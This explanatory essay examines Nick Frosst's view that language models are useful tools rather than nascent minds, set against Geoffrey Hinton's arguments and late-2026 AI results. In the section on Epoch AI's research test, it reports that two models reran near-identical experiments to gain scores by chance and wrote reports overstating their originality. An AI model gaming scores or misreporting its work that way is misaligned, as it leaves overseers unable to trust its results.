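# Nick Frosst's view of large language models as tools, not nascent minds

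## Who Nick Frosst is and what he means by a tool

Nick Frosst is a Canadian computer scientist and one of the three founders of Cohere, a Toronto company that builds large language models for businesses and governments. A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next in a piece of writing. LLMs became famous when the San Francisco company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the people who build them have argued ever since about what they are. Some think LLMs are the first form of a new kind of mind that may come to equal or surpass the human mind. Frosst sees them as very useful predictors of text and actions, and he expects them to keep improving but not to become minds. He disagrees about this with Geoffrey Hinton, the pioneer of neural networks who trained him as a researcher.

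Frosst explained his reasons at length on the Product Market Fit Show, a podcast for start-up founders, in the episode *He built Cohere into a $5.5B AI startup*, soon after Cohere's July 2024 funding round. A language model takes in a series of words and predicts the likely next one, and in his view that is all the technology has ever been. He argues that people learn and think differently, because they act in the world, make predictions about it, test them, and use language to communicate what they have found. He concludes that improving a language model makes it a better predictor, and so a better tool, but brings it no closer to being a person. The two premises support this conclusion only if a system that learns by prediction cannot, by getting better at it, gain abilities that people acquire in other ways. Much of the dispute over his view is about that assumption.

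### From Toronto to Cohere

In *Could AI become smarter than humans?*, an episode of the CNN podcast Terms of Service, Frosst recalled that he took up AI around 2010 because wanting to make something you can talk to seemed to him a very human wish. He studied computer science at the University of Toronto and worked there under Hinton. When he started machine learning research in 2012 or 2013, the university's AlexNet, a program that sorted photographs into a thousand classes, had already shown that neural networks could do something practical, and he remembers thinking that he was too late. He later became Hinton's first hire at the Toronto laboratory of Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups. He credits Hinton with teaching him everything he knows about the subject.

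Cohere grew out of *Attention Is All You Need*, a 2017 paper by other Google researchers, including Aidan Gomez, now Cohere's chief executive. The paper introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Frosst told A Product Market Fit Show that in 2019, Gomez noticed that a single model trained on as much text as possible was the best one for both pulling numbers out of a PDF and summarising a phone call. Until then, the best way to make a program recognise cats, for example, had been to train a model only on cats. Gomez persuaded Frosst and a third founder, Ivan Zhang, that they could build a company on this idea. According to a December 2023 Canadian Press profile on iNFOnews, Cohere began in 2019 and Frosst joined in 2020. He was its chief technology officer for a while, then gave up the title and has since done whatever work needed doing.

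Cohere has almost no consumer business. It sells Command, a family of text-generating models, along with models for searching a firm's documents, and North, a platform on which employees can give tasks to an AI system. Customers can run all of these on their own machines to keep confidential data in-house. They include the telephone company Bell, the bank RBC and the Canadian government. In February 2026, BetaKit's *Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst wants to build more Canadian, less Silicon Valley-centric AI* put annual recurring revenue at US$240 million and the company's latest valuation at US$7 billion. In April, Cohere announced a merger with the German firm Aleph Alpha.

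On 29 October 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, committed the government to an equity investment of up to 1.6 billion Canadian dollars in Cohere. *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists the conditions, which include payment in stages, at least 1,000 new technical jobs in the country by 2030, and a headquarters that stays in Canada. The money is part of a financing round that Cohere hopes could reach $7 billion, as Potter (2026) reported in *Ottawa's $1.6 billion stake in Cohere comes with a promise to stay*. Frosst therefore has a large stake in the idea that the valuable product is a reliable office tool and not an artificial person. He likes to point out that rivals who forecast artificial persons have a stake in their forecast too. These interests don't settle who is right, but Frosst's is a reason to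 treat his figures about his own customers as a seller's figures.

### How a language model is made

An LLM is a neural network, a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that together turn an input into an output. Training means adjusting these numbers a little at a time until the outputs improve. In the first and largest stage, pretraining, developers run terabytes of text through the network and adjust it to give a higher probability to the word that came next. This produces a base model, which continues documents. Frosst gives the example of a poem about a fish. Asking a base model for one works badly because web pages seldom consist of a request followed by what was requested. The trick was to type the top of a page that would contain the poem, something like "The following is a poem about a fish" with a colon and a new line, and let the model fill in the rest.

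Chat tuning made the trick unnecessary. Developers train the base model further on example conversations and on people's feedback about its replies, after which it responds to plain requests. Frosst thinks this stage mainly makes the model easier to use rather than more capable, and that a patient user could already get nearly everything ChatGPT offered at its release from a base model. He was surprised by how little data the tuning took. Before ChatGPT, he had been running chatbots using long prompts formatted as chat logs, and he and his colleagues had not realised that a modest amount of extra training would work better. The tuning also affects requests that its examples don't cover. A model tuned on conversations in which nobody asks for a summary will still write one when a user asks. Frosst acknowledged that the field doesn't understand why very well.

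In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer, the answer gets a score, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. In chat tuning, the scores come from human preferences. Developers now also reward outcomes that a computer can check, such as a correct answer to a math problem or a program that passes its tests. Frosst's 2024 account covers only learning from human feedback. The omission matters for his argument because a model rewarded for correct outcomes is no longer merely matching text that people have written.

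An agent is a language model connected to tools such as search, email or a database, which it calls step by step to finish a task. Frosst at first resisted using the word because he dislikes ascribing agency to a sequence model, his preferred name for an LLM, and he accepted it only because everyone else had. For him, the simplest agent is a model that answers a question by predicting what to search for, running the search, and writing an answer from the results. With more tools, the same procedure can handle a longer request, such as plotting the five biggest customers of the past two months, adding the three newest leads from the past week, summarising each of those businesses, and emailing the result to the boss. The model is still predicting sequences, but some of the items in them are now commands to other software. In a May 2026 interview with Maclean's, *Can AI Do Good?*, he described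 the technology as good at predicting the next word and also "the next line of code or action to take".

### The test for handing work to a model

Frosst's rule of thumb for using language models, which he follows himself and gives to customers, shows most clearly what he means by a tool. On Terms of Service, he told listeners to give a language model tasks that they know how to do, that will simply take time, and for which all the information is on the computer.

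The programme's host, Clare Duffy, asked when AI would file her expenses, and her question shows how the test applies. Filing expenses means going through email, looking at photographs of receipts, checking which items the employer's policy covers, such as dinner but not beer, and entering the claim in the company's system. Any employee can do it, everything needed is in digital form, and the work is tedious. Frosst had not yet filed an expense claim with Cohere's model. It could read his email and images, but he thought it had no access to the filing system. He expected that to change within the year.

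Because the user must already know how to do the task, they can also tell whether the model has done it properly, and judgement stays with a person. The requirement that the information be on a computer excludes the large part of most jobs spent dealing with people and reading subtle cues, which is why Frosst expects models to augment workers more than replace them. The last condition excludes whatever people do for its own sake. Frosst sings in an indie rock band, Good Kid, and does not let a model write his lyrics, because he is not trying to write them faster. He does not want help answering his friends either, though he did let a model write out the details of his wedding invitation.

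This rule of thumb is advice about delegation and sets no limit on what a model can do. A model might well succeed at something its user could not have done. Frosst makes separate claims about limits. In 2024 he said that an LLM would not be useful for plotting a business strategy or picking tomorrow's rising stocks, because sequence models cannot do high-level conceptual work. New evidence about what models can do bears on that claim, but not on the rule of thumb.

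His examples of good uses are deliberately unglamorous. In 2023 he gave the example of extracting details from résumés so that applicants don't have to fill out a questionnaire. In a January 2025 CNBC interview, reposted by Newsio (2025), he said that companies in health care, banking and information technology ask him about human resources, payroll, research and fraud detection. He told Maclean's about bankers who use models to get through quarterly earnings reports, and about a health-care organisation whose roughly 1.5 million patients can now book appointments through a chatbot.

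Cohere's motto is "ROI, not AGI", meaning return on investment rather than artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI that matches people across cognitive tasks. The motto reflects Frosst's view that existing models could already do far more than they do, and that mostly privacy, cost, clumsy interfaces and missing connections to a company's data hold them back. He also thinks developers train models for the wrong tasks, such as writing great poetry and solving integrals, when most office workers spend their day searching through messages, answering customers and checking spreadsheet formulas.

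His evidence for the benefits comes from Cohere itself. He has said that some customers became 50 per cent more productive in a workflow. Asked about a much-quoted MIT study in which 95 per cent of companies' generative AI pilots failed, he said Cohere's share was closer to the inverse. That may be so, but the two figures may not measure the same thing. He was comparing deployments that reached regular use with those that stalled at the demonstration stage, and he gave no details of the count.

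For Frosst, a tool should also follow the instructions of whoever deploys it. In a talk to AI safety trainees in Toronto in June 2026, reported by Romanska (2026) in *Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst on sovereign AI and building the future*, he said that models should follow the preamble, "And that's it." The preamble is the set of instructions that the deploying organisation places ahead of the user's messages. Frosst would put social norms in the preamble rather than in training, so that a private firm could forbid hacking while a national security agency, which needs to probe its own defences, could allow it. On this view, a model should not hold values of its own, and the deployer is responsible for what it does.

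### An enthusiast, and where he has said so

Frosst still expects the technology to matter a great deal. He has called the augmentation of work "massively transformative", and in June 2026 he spoke of a "grand technological revolution". He compares AI to the printing press, electricity and the internet, and most often to the personal computer. He told Maclean's that in ten years the arrival of AI will look much like the rollout of the PC. The comparison implies that AI, like the PC, will change a great many jobs, but that people will get used to it and won't take it for a colleague. He also told The Peak, a Canadian publication, that AI will eventually be boring, in the best way.

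Frosst has not been entirely consistent about whether the progress of language models has surprised him. In 2024 he said that things had gone pretty much as he expected, except for the data efficiency of human feedback. On Terms of Service he said that language models had kept surprising him with how good they are ever since he left Google. That second statement has some weight, because a forecaster who keeps being surprised by progress has reason to be careful about predicting where it will stop, though he may only have been modest in front of a live audience.

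The record consists of interviews and stage talks, not papers. Frosst's disagreement with Hinton was already public in the Canadian Press profile of December 2023. After the long podcast of 2024 and the CNBC interview, he appeared on the 20VC podcast in September 2025 and argued that more computing power alone would not produce AGI. BetaKit covered that appearance in *Academically disingenuous* (2025). In February 2026 he told the Vector Institute's research conference in Toronto that AI is "super useful" but not "a god inside a computer". Over the next weeks he was a guest on Eye On A.I.'s *#321 Nick Frosst* (2026), First Time Founders' *Is Cohere the Next AI Powerhouse?* (2026) and AI Applied's *Cohere Co-Founder Nick Frosst on Enterprise AI and Sovereignty* (2026). The Maclean's interview followed in May and the talk to the safety trainees in June. The Terms of Service episode must also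 date from 2026, since Duffy places Cohere's August 2025 valuation in the previous year.

In his spoken answers, Frosst seldom defines "intelligent" or "human-like" before using them, as a paper would have had to. Part of what he has said survives only in a journalist's paraphrase. His colleagues' statements don't fill these gaps. In Cohere's essay of 13 September 2026, *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, Gomez writes that many people underestimate the scale and pace of the change to come, and that cyberattacks are getting cheaper faster than defences are getting better. Frosst may agree with both points, but Gomez is the essay's only named author.

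## The argument from next-word prediction: do language models understand or reason?

Frosst's doubts about what language models can do start from his description of how they work. In mid-2024 he told A Product Market Fit Show that they only predict the next word based on a dataset, and he said much the same to The New York Times in May 2025. In the passage that Slashdot's *Why We're Unlikely to Get Artificial General Intelligence Any Time Soon* reproduces, he added that image models do the same with pixels, and that people do something very different. He concludes from this description that models will be useful for tasks that someone has specified, but not for what he called "high level conceptual stuff". The description fits pretraining well, but it is much less clear that his conclusion follows from it.

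### The arithmetic of the next word

Given the words so far, a language model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but the arithmetic is the same.) Multiplying these probabilities together gives the probability of a whole text:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The upright bar means "given". For the text "the fish swims", a half-trained model might give "the" a probability of 0.05 as the first word, "fish" 0.01 after "the", and "swims" 0.2 after "the fish". The whole text then has a probability of 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.2, or one in ten thousand.

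Pretraining adjusts the network's weights to reduce a quantity called the loss, the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

loss = −(1/n) × (ln P(w₁) + ln P(w₂ | w₁) + … + ln P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁))

The loss for the fish sentence is about 3.07. If an adjustment raises the probability of "swims" from 0.2 to 0.4 and leaves the rest unchanged, the loss falls to about 2.84.

Frosst describes this procedure fairly. But the first formula is an identity of probability theory, so it holds for any source of text. If we knew the probabilities, we could break up the output of a novelist or a management consultant word by word in the same way. Producing text one word at a time therefore doesn't rule out any text, however clever. A particular network does have limits, which come from its size, its training and the amount of calculation it can do before each word. Anyone who wants to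 show that language models cannot plan a business strategy has to show that these limits prevent it.

### From the fish poem to the agent

Frosst's way to get a poem about a fish from a base model is to type the top of a page that would contain one. This changes the text the model continues, but not its weights. To use invented numbers, the probability that the model continues "write me a poem about a fish" with a poem might be only 2 per cent, because on the web such a line is more likely to belong to a list of school exercises. After "The following is a poem about a fish", it might be 80 per cent. Chat tuning changes the weights so that the bare request is very likely to produce a poem. Frosst has good reason to say that this made the models easier to use without adding much ability, since the base model could already write the poem given the right prompt.

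Frosst was surprised that a tuned model will write a summary on request even when its examples contain no such request, and that surprise is harder to reconcile with his view. When the podcast's host asked why tuning works, he first said that more training on a kind of sequence makes a model better at that kind of sequence, which fits his description. He saw at once that this doesn't cover requests missing from the examples, and he admitted he had no better explanation, which weakens his argument. He and his colleagues did not foresee what a small amount of extra data would do, even though they knew the training objective and had years of experience with base models, so the same knowledge is a weak basis for saying what such models will never do.

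Frosst's dislike of the word "agent" comes from the same description. Yet in 2026 he told Maclean's that models now predict code and actions too, and agreed that "at a very base level" they had gone from talkers to doers. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Claude's developer, Anthropic, had called agents troublesome little genies, and Frosst was less receptive to that description.

One can share Frosst's dislike of the genies and still notice that "predict" has a broader meaning when it is applied to actions. When a model predicts the next word of an existing document, the right answer is the word the writer used. The next action in a new task, such as which file to open, can only be judged by whether it helps. If predicting an action just means choosing one that helps, then a good predictor of actions is a system that is good at getting things done, and calling a model a predictor doesn't rule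 out much.

Frosst himself uses language models for the kind of specified task he thinks they can do. By 2024 he would have Cohere's model look up statistics and turn them into a graph or a one-page summary, and he had stopped routinely checking its citations because they had always been right. He thought business strategy and predicting tomorrow's stock prices were beyond the models. Stock prices are a poor test because hardly anyone can predict them reliably. Strategy is a better test, though it is hard to grade. He cited no experiment to support this limit and based it only on the description of models as next-word predictors. In 2026 he still spoke of "fundamental limitations" but did not list specific tasks.

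### What it takes to predict well

A training objective defines success but doesn't specify what a network must compute to achieve it. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, an essay in the Substack newsletter AGI Friday, illustrates this with a doctor's case notes, which can be harder to predict than to write. A doctor who writes that a bat farmer came in with a cough and then spiked a fever is only recording what happened. A model has to predict "spikes a fever" from the preceding text. The fact that coughs and fevers often occur together helps, but past a certain point the model's predictions improve only if it has something like a theory of the disease.

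Hinton concludes that models which predict language this well understand it. In a June 2025 lecture at the University of Toronto, before a public discussion with Frosst, he argued that LLMs understand language and do not merely regurgitate it, according to the university's *Geoffrey Hinton discusses promise and perils of AI at Toronto Tech Week*. *Frontiers of AI*, a set of notes by an attendee, justunsix, outlines his reasoning. A network turns each word into a list of numbers, its features, and uses the features of the words so far to predict the next word. When the prediction is wrong, training corrects the network. Hinton compared words to Lego blocks, which can approximate any three-dimensional shape, except that words also "shake hands" with their neighbours. On this view, the meaning of a sentence lies in how its words fit together, and a network that has learned to fit words together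 in new sentences has learned what they mean.

This gives "understanding" a definite sense, and LLMs plainly have a good deal of understanding in that sense. People who reserve the word for beings with bodies or experiences will not be persuaded, and successful prediction cannot settle that disagreement. But what models can do does not depend on settling it, because it is enough that learning to predict the next word can produce features that capture meaning.

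The blogger Scott Alexander puts the objection more generally in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, where he accuses people who call AI "just" a next-token predictor of confusing levels. Evolution shaped the human brain for survival and reproduction, but someone doing a sum is thinking about numbers, not offspring. Similarly, next-word prediction shapes a network but doesn't describe what happens inside it. His best example is how Claude predicts where a line will break on a page, which is literally a next-token task. Anthropic's researchers found that the network tracks its position in the line along helical curves in a six-dimensional space, and rotates them to compare quantities. Nobody could have worked that out from the training objective. Alexander also believes that human brains learn largely by predicting their sensory input, but his objection to inferring a network's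 mechanism from its training objective doesn't depend on this. The analogy with evolution can't show that any given network has learned to reason, because that requires examining the network itself.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did so with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, while it wrote a rhyming couplet. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It might have improvised word by word and looked for a rhyme only at the end of the line, or it might have chosen the rhyme first and built the line to reach it. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the team expected improvisation and had set out to show that the model did not plan ahead.

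Individual neurons in a network are hard to interpret, so the researchers first built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million "features", units that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They used the copy to trace which features contributed to the word "rabbit". Then they turned those features up or down in the original model to see whether its output changed as they had predicted from the trace.

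The researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When they suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "habit". When they suppressed the feature for the rhyme, it ended in "jaguar", as TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reported. When they suppressed both rhyme words and switched on a feature for "green", taken from another poem, the model wrote a sensible line that ended in "green". These changes had an effect only when made at the line break. The planned word also influenced the words before it, since the "rabbit" features helped produce "like", which sets up the comparison. When the researchers injected words in a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70 per cent of the time.

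The evidence has gaps. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and they say their method gives a satisfying picture for roughly a quarter of the prompts they have tried. The experiment also used Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is a finished product and not a base model, so it can't show which stage of training produced the planning. One of the researchers gave a simple reason to think that prediction alone could produce it, on the forum LessWrong in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*. Asked what to call someone who studies the stars, a model that is about to answer "An astronomer" can choose "An" over "A" only if the next word already influences the choice.

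The experiment shows that a system which outputs one word at a time can work more than one word ahead, although choosing a rhyme seven words ahead is far simpler than devising corporate strategy. Frosst has never made the crude claim that such a system can work only one word ahead, but it is hard to see how he gets from next-word prediction to the conclusion that language models can't do conceptual work without assuming something similar.

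### Training on outcomes

So far the description itself has gone unchallenged. Reinforcement learning puts it in doubt, because training no longer aims to reduce the loss but to raise the average score of the model's answers:

average score = sum over all possible answers of P(answer | question) × score(answer)

This formula includes no existing text. Suppose a puzzle has a tempting wrong answer that 70 per cent of web pages give, while the other 30 per cent give the right one. A perfect predictor of web pages would assign the two answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and pretraining would penalise any departure from those figures. If this model is then trained with a checker that awards 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one, its average score starts at 0.3, and training pushes the probability of the right answer towards 1. This makes the model better at solving the puzzle but worse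 at predicting what people write about it.

The same goes for the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. If an unusual line of reasoning leads to correct results, training makes it more likely, even if no one has ever written it down. After such training, the model's probabilities are closer to a policy, a rule for choosing what to write, and are no longer estimates of what comes next in a dataset.

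Alexander's post records a reply from commenters on an article by the journalist Kelsey Piper, who said that later training only adds layers to a machine that basically runs on next-token prediction. They are right about how the models are built. Reinforcement learning usually starts from a pretrained network, and the finished model still produces a probability for each possible next token, so "sequence model" remains a good name for it. But Frosst's 2024 description also said "based on a dataset they were trained on", which no longer fits. That phrase had made a low limit on the models' abilities plausible, by suggesting that a model can only reproduce what people have already written.

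### The limit and the results of late 2026

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that Christopher Sogge posed in 1991. Waves can focus very sharply, but the conjecture states that the most extreme focusing must be brief, so at a typical moment waves are far less focused than in the worst case. 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* that Guth, Wang and Zhang proved the conjecture in two dimensions in 2019, and that Wang and Zahl settled the three-dimensional case of the related Kakeya conjecture in 2025. OpenAI's proof covers every dimension and implies both the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture. The key to the proof is a newly constructed auxiliary partial differential equation.

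The second result concerned the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is about the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true or false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. The hypothesis was that, in the worst case, the time every method takes to solve this problem grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI's system proved it false. According to *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现* (张, 2026), the model produced its refutation in ordinary mathematical language on 16 October and the proof of local smoothing two days later. Each was in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, by the day after it was produced. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who first proposed the hypothesis with Francis Zane, agreed with Ryan Williams of MIT to lead the effort to examine and explain the refutation.

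These results are hard to place on the modest side of Frosst's line. Inventing an auxiliary equation that opens up a 35-year-old problem is conceptual work by any ordinary standard. The refutation is also awkward for him, because a model that merely repeated the literature would have endorsed the hypothesis. Researchers generally believed it, and hundreds of papers took it as their starting point.

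Other evidence from the same month looks better for Frosst. The research group Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a new method of training AI, and *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarised the results. Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, without internet access, to try to beat a strong existing technique. The yardstick was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human-invented method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced it.

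On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain. It also made training much slower, and correcting for this reduced the figure to 15 per cent. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique failed to improve performance, according to Owen and Bye. Both models reran nearly identical experiments to get a better score by chance, and both wrote reports that made their work look more original than it was. Newer models that already had information about the human method did not fully match it either, so a shortage of ideas cannot fully explain the shortfall.

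*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay on two case studies, comes to a similar judgement. Agents did all the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had written the original papers rejected both results. Progress has been quick but incomplete on the everyday work of a research organisation, which is closer to what Frosst had in mind. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models some of Epoch's regular tasks, including planning research projects, and the best two averaged 65 per cent. Hong's (2026) follow-up with newer models, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

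Frosst was therefore right that models would find some high-level work much harder than routine work, and in late 2026 they still do. But his argument puts the boundary in the wrong place. A proof of a deep conjecture is highly conceptual, and a computer can check it. A research programme or a business strategy may involve less difficult ideas, but its quality takes months to show and experts disagree about it. The most likely explanation is that reinforcement learning works best on tasks that can be scored quickly and reliably. Checkability doesn't fully explain the pattern, since the Epoch task had a numerical score too, though each experiment was slow and expensive and the models could exploit the noise. Still, it explains the pattern much better than next-word prediction does, because the same kind of system does well on one side of the boundary and poorly on the other.

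Frosst's argument has a problem whichever way "sequence model" is defined. If the term covers any network that produces its output one item at a time, however it was trained, then a sequence model proved the local smoothing conjecture, and the limit he set in 2024 was too low. If it covers only networks that estimate what comes next in existing text, the limit may be correct for those, but the leading models have since had a different kind of training, so the premise no longer describes them.

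Frosst could answer that he never meant mathematics and that his example was business strategy. That is fair, and no 2026 result shows a model running a company well, but his claim would then need a new reason. If models are poor strategists because strategies are hard to score, any system that learns from scored attempts would have the same difficulty, whether or not it predicts words. The difficulty would also shrink as developers found better ways to judge open-ended work.

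## How he compares language models with human minds: learning, brains and consciousness

Frosst's second argument is that people learn differently from language models, by acting in the world and testing their predictions about it. In 2024, the host of A Product Market Fit Show asked him why language models would not lead to human-level AI. He allowed that people also do a little next-word guessing, but said they use language to pass on what they have learned in other ways. Language models do only the language part, and he expected them never to do more. His degree covered cognitive science as well as computer science, according to the University of Toronto.

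### Learning from the world and learning from text

A rough calculation shows how differently children and language models learn. A child who hears ten million words a year, which is towards the top of the usual estimates, has heard a hundred million by the age of ten. As plain text, that would fill less than a gigabyte. Frosst says a language model learns from terabytes of text, and a single terabyte is more than a thousand times as much. Children can learn from so few words partly because they have other sources of information. A toddler who keeps pushing a cup off the table is learning about gravity and how parents react.

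It follows that a language model is not intelligent in the way a person is, if that includes how the intelligence came about, but the model may still be able to do as much. The best chess programs learned by playing millions of games against themselves, which no person has ever done, and they beat every human player. To show that learning differently limits what a model can do, Frosst would have to name something that people learn by acting and that can't be learned from text or any other training a model might receive. Riding a bicycle is a plausible example, but most office work is not, because people have written so much of it down, including the results of their experiments.

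The claim that models do only the language part is also less accurate than it was. A coding agent writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and tries again, which is a small experiment with a real result. Frosst's own company, Cohere, does something similar. In September 2025, BetaKit reported, he said that Cohere can test its models in "fake companies" before it deploys them in real ones. A simulated company consists only of messages and software, but a model's actions there have consequences that developers can use to correct it.

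Hinton agrees that acting helps neural networks learn. In a 2023 talk, he said they could learn much faster if they manipulated the physical world, according to the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*. He treats this as a way to speed up learning that already works, whereas Frosst treats it as the main thing missing.

Frosst has a better point about what happens after training. According to Burke's *TechWeek Toronto*, a blog post for a data-storage company, he argued at the 2025 debate with Hinton that models rely mainly on their original training and show little adaptive learning, while Hinton thought them much more adept. Each was describing something true. A model can pick up a new format or an invented word from a few examples in its prompt and use it correctly straight away. But its weights normally stay the same while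 people use it, so it begins the next conversation without what it learned unless someone saves notes for it or trains it again. This limits today's products, but developers can work on it without giving up language models.

### Broca's area and Wernicke's area

Frosst made the comparison more specific by describing two regions of the brain. Damage to one leaves a person able to produce well-formed sentences that mean nothing, while damage to the other leaves a person able to communicate, but without correct syntax. He thinks language models have automated something like the syntax region, but that the brain does much more.

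He has the symptoms about right. Nineteenth-century doctors linked halting, ungrammatical speech to Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, and fluent but empty speech to Wernicke's area, further back. Neuroscience no longer supports a neat division into a grammar region and a meaning region. Damage confined to Broca's area often causes no lasting Broca's aphasia, the speech disorder named after it. Brain scans by the MIT neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko and her colleagues show that the frontal and temporal parts of the language network each respond to both word meanings and sentence structure.

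The comparison also fits language models badly. A system with syntax and no semantics would talk like a patient with Wernicke's aphasia, in smooth sentences that convey little. It could not pull an applicant's skills out of a résumé or summarise a phone call, both jobs that Frosst recommends giving to language models. He hedged the comparison with "kind of", and it is best taken as a loose illustration.

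The research offers Frosst a stronger argument, one that doesn't require him to mention Broca. Some people with severe aphasia, who can barely produce or understand a sentence, can still do arithmetic, solve logic problems and play chess. In healthy people, the language network is mostly quiet during such tasks, and other brain regions handle them. Human thought therefore depends much less on language than it seems to the person thinking. Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues applied this to language models in a 2024 paper, separating command of a language's rules and patterns from the ability to use language to reason and get things done. They judged that models had largely mastered the first but were inconsistent at the second.

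Even this version describes how brains divide up the work, and an artificial network need not divide it the same way. The systems that produced the mathematical proofs of October 2026 began as language models, although people do mathematics largely with brain regions outside the language network.

### Whether neural networks work like brains

In May 2026 Frosst told Maclean's that Hinton had worked on neural networks to understand the brain, "which is funny, because I don't think neural nets work anything like brains". Hinton said at the Toronto debate that neural nets and brains work similarly, according to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton says AI companies resistant to "regulations with teeth"*.

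Hinton gave his fullest recent explanation in a February 2026 episode of StarTalk, transcribed by The Singju Post (2026). A brain and an artificial network both consist of many simple units whose connections vary in strength. In both, he says, a word corresponds to a pattern of activity across many units, and "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" produce similar patterns. In a network that recognises birds, early units can detect edges, later ones combine edges into a possible beak or eye, and still later ones combine those into a head. The early visual cortex also contains edge detectors, although Hinton joked that his rough account would horrify many neuroscientists.

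Hinton also sees a likeness between the mistakes of language models and those of people. John Dean, the White House lawyer who testified about the Watergate cover-up, described Oval Office meetings without knowing they had been taped. He got the gist right but attributed remarks to the wrong people and placed people at meetings they had not attended. In Hinton's view, Dean had no stored record to consult and was rebuilding the meetings from the connections in his brain. Hinton argues that a chatbot that invents a detail is doing much the same, so its errors make it more like a person.

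But Hinton also conceded that although engineers can work out whether each connection in an artificial network should get stronger or weaker, nobody knows how a brain gets that information. He counts this as his own failure to understand the brain. This large gap matters more than the edge detectors, because the disagreement with Frosst is largely about learning. "Anything like" is too strong, because the two kinds of network share some real structure, but Hinton can't point to a known learning method that they have in common.

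### A body, and perhaps a death

Frosst still sees no reason why people could not one day build a computer that is intelligent in the way humans are, because he does not believe the mind is separate from matter (he told A Product Market Fit Show that he is "not a dualist"). He imagines that such a computer would need several human limitations, probably including a body, and that it "may need to be mortal in some sense". When the host asked why, he said he didn't know.

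He presented this as a guess. The part about a body fits his account of learning, since a body lets a learner act. He gave no reason for the part about mortality, though one may be that a creature that can die has something at stake in its predictions.

Hinton uses the word "mortal" in a different sense. He spoke of "mortal computation" in his Toronto lecture, according to the notes by justunsix. A person's knowledge depends on one particular brain and dies with it, so a teacher can pass it on only slowly, to a student who will adapt it. Identical copies of a digital model can share what they learn by exchanging changes to their weights. Hinton concludes that digital computation is better where energy is plentiful. He therefore regards mortality as a handicap that digital machines don't have, while Frosst suspects that a machine might need it to be like us. The two views are compatible, because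 a machine could be quite unlike a person and still hold more knowledge.

### The debate of 25 June 2025

Frosst and Hinton discussed consciousness before an audience at the University of Toronto's Convocation Hall, with the CBC journalist Nora Young moderating. Consciousness here means subjective experience, or what it is like, if anything, to be a given system. Hinton suggested in 2023 that chatbots might have it. By 2025 he insisted that they can, and called them "quite close to [humans]" in this respect, according to the University of Toronto.

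Hinton's argument begins with a person who has drunk too much and reports a subjective experience of little pink elephants. Most people, he says, picture the mind as an inner theatre in which the elephants appear to an audience of one. Since no real elephants are there, philosophers suppose that these are made of special mental stuff called qualia. Hinton, following the late philosopher Daniel Dennett, thinks this picture is wrong. In his view, the drinker is saying that their perception is misleading them, and is explaining how by describing what would have to be in the room for it to be accurate. The elephants are then hypothetical animals, and there is no need to suppose an inner theatre.

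Hinton then imagines a chatbot with a camera and a robot arm, trained to point at objects. Someone secretly puts a prism in front of the lens, and the chatbot points to one side of the object. When it learns about the prism, it says that the object was straight ahead but that it had the subjective experience that the object was off to one side. Hinton says the chatbot would be using "subjective experience" exactly as people do, and would therefore have had one. The version with the elephants and the prism comes from StarTalk, but according to notes by justunsix, in Toronto he also used the example of a chatbot with an obstructed sensor.

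If "subjective experience" means only what Hinton says it means, the conclusion follows. But his definition covers too much. Suppose someone sticks tape over a car's parking sensor, and the car displays an obstacle half a metre away. A diagnostic program finds the fault and logs that the sensor had indicated an obstacle where the road was clear. The log entry meets Hinton's definition, since it describes a misleading perception in terms of what would have made it accurate, yet few people would credit the car with an experience. Hinton could accept that result, or he could add a further condition, such as a rich and flexible model of the world, but then that condition would determine which systems have experiences. People who believe in an inner life will also say that he has left out what they were asking about, which is how the elephants look to the drinker.

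The example also only weakly supports the claim that chatbots are close to people in consciousness. At most, it shows that a chatbot with a camera can have some subjective experience, and it gives no way to measure how much. It doesn't apply to text-only models, because they have no camera.

Frosst replied that language models are "more conscious than a rock and less conscious than a tree". The line is funny, but if he meant it, he thinks consciousness comes in degrees and that language models have very little of it, though more than none. He would also have to think trees are at least slightly conscious. Most people would say that neither rocks nor trees are conscious, which leaves no room for anything in between.

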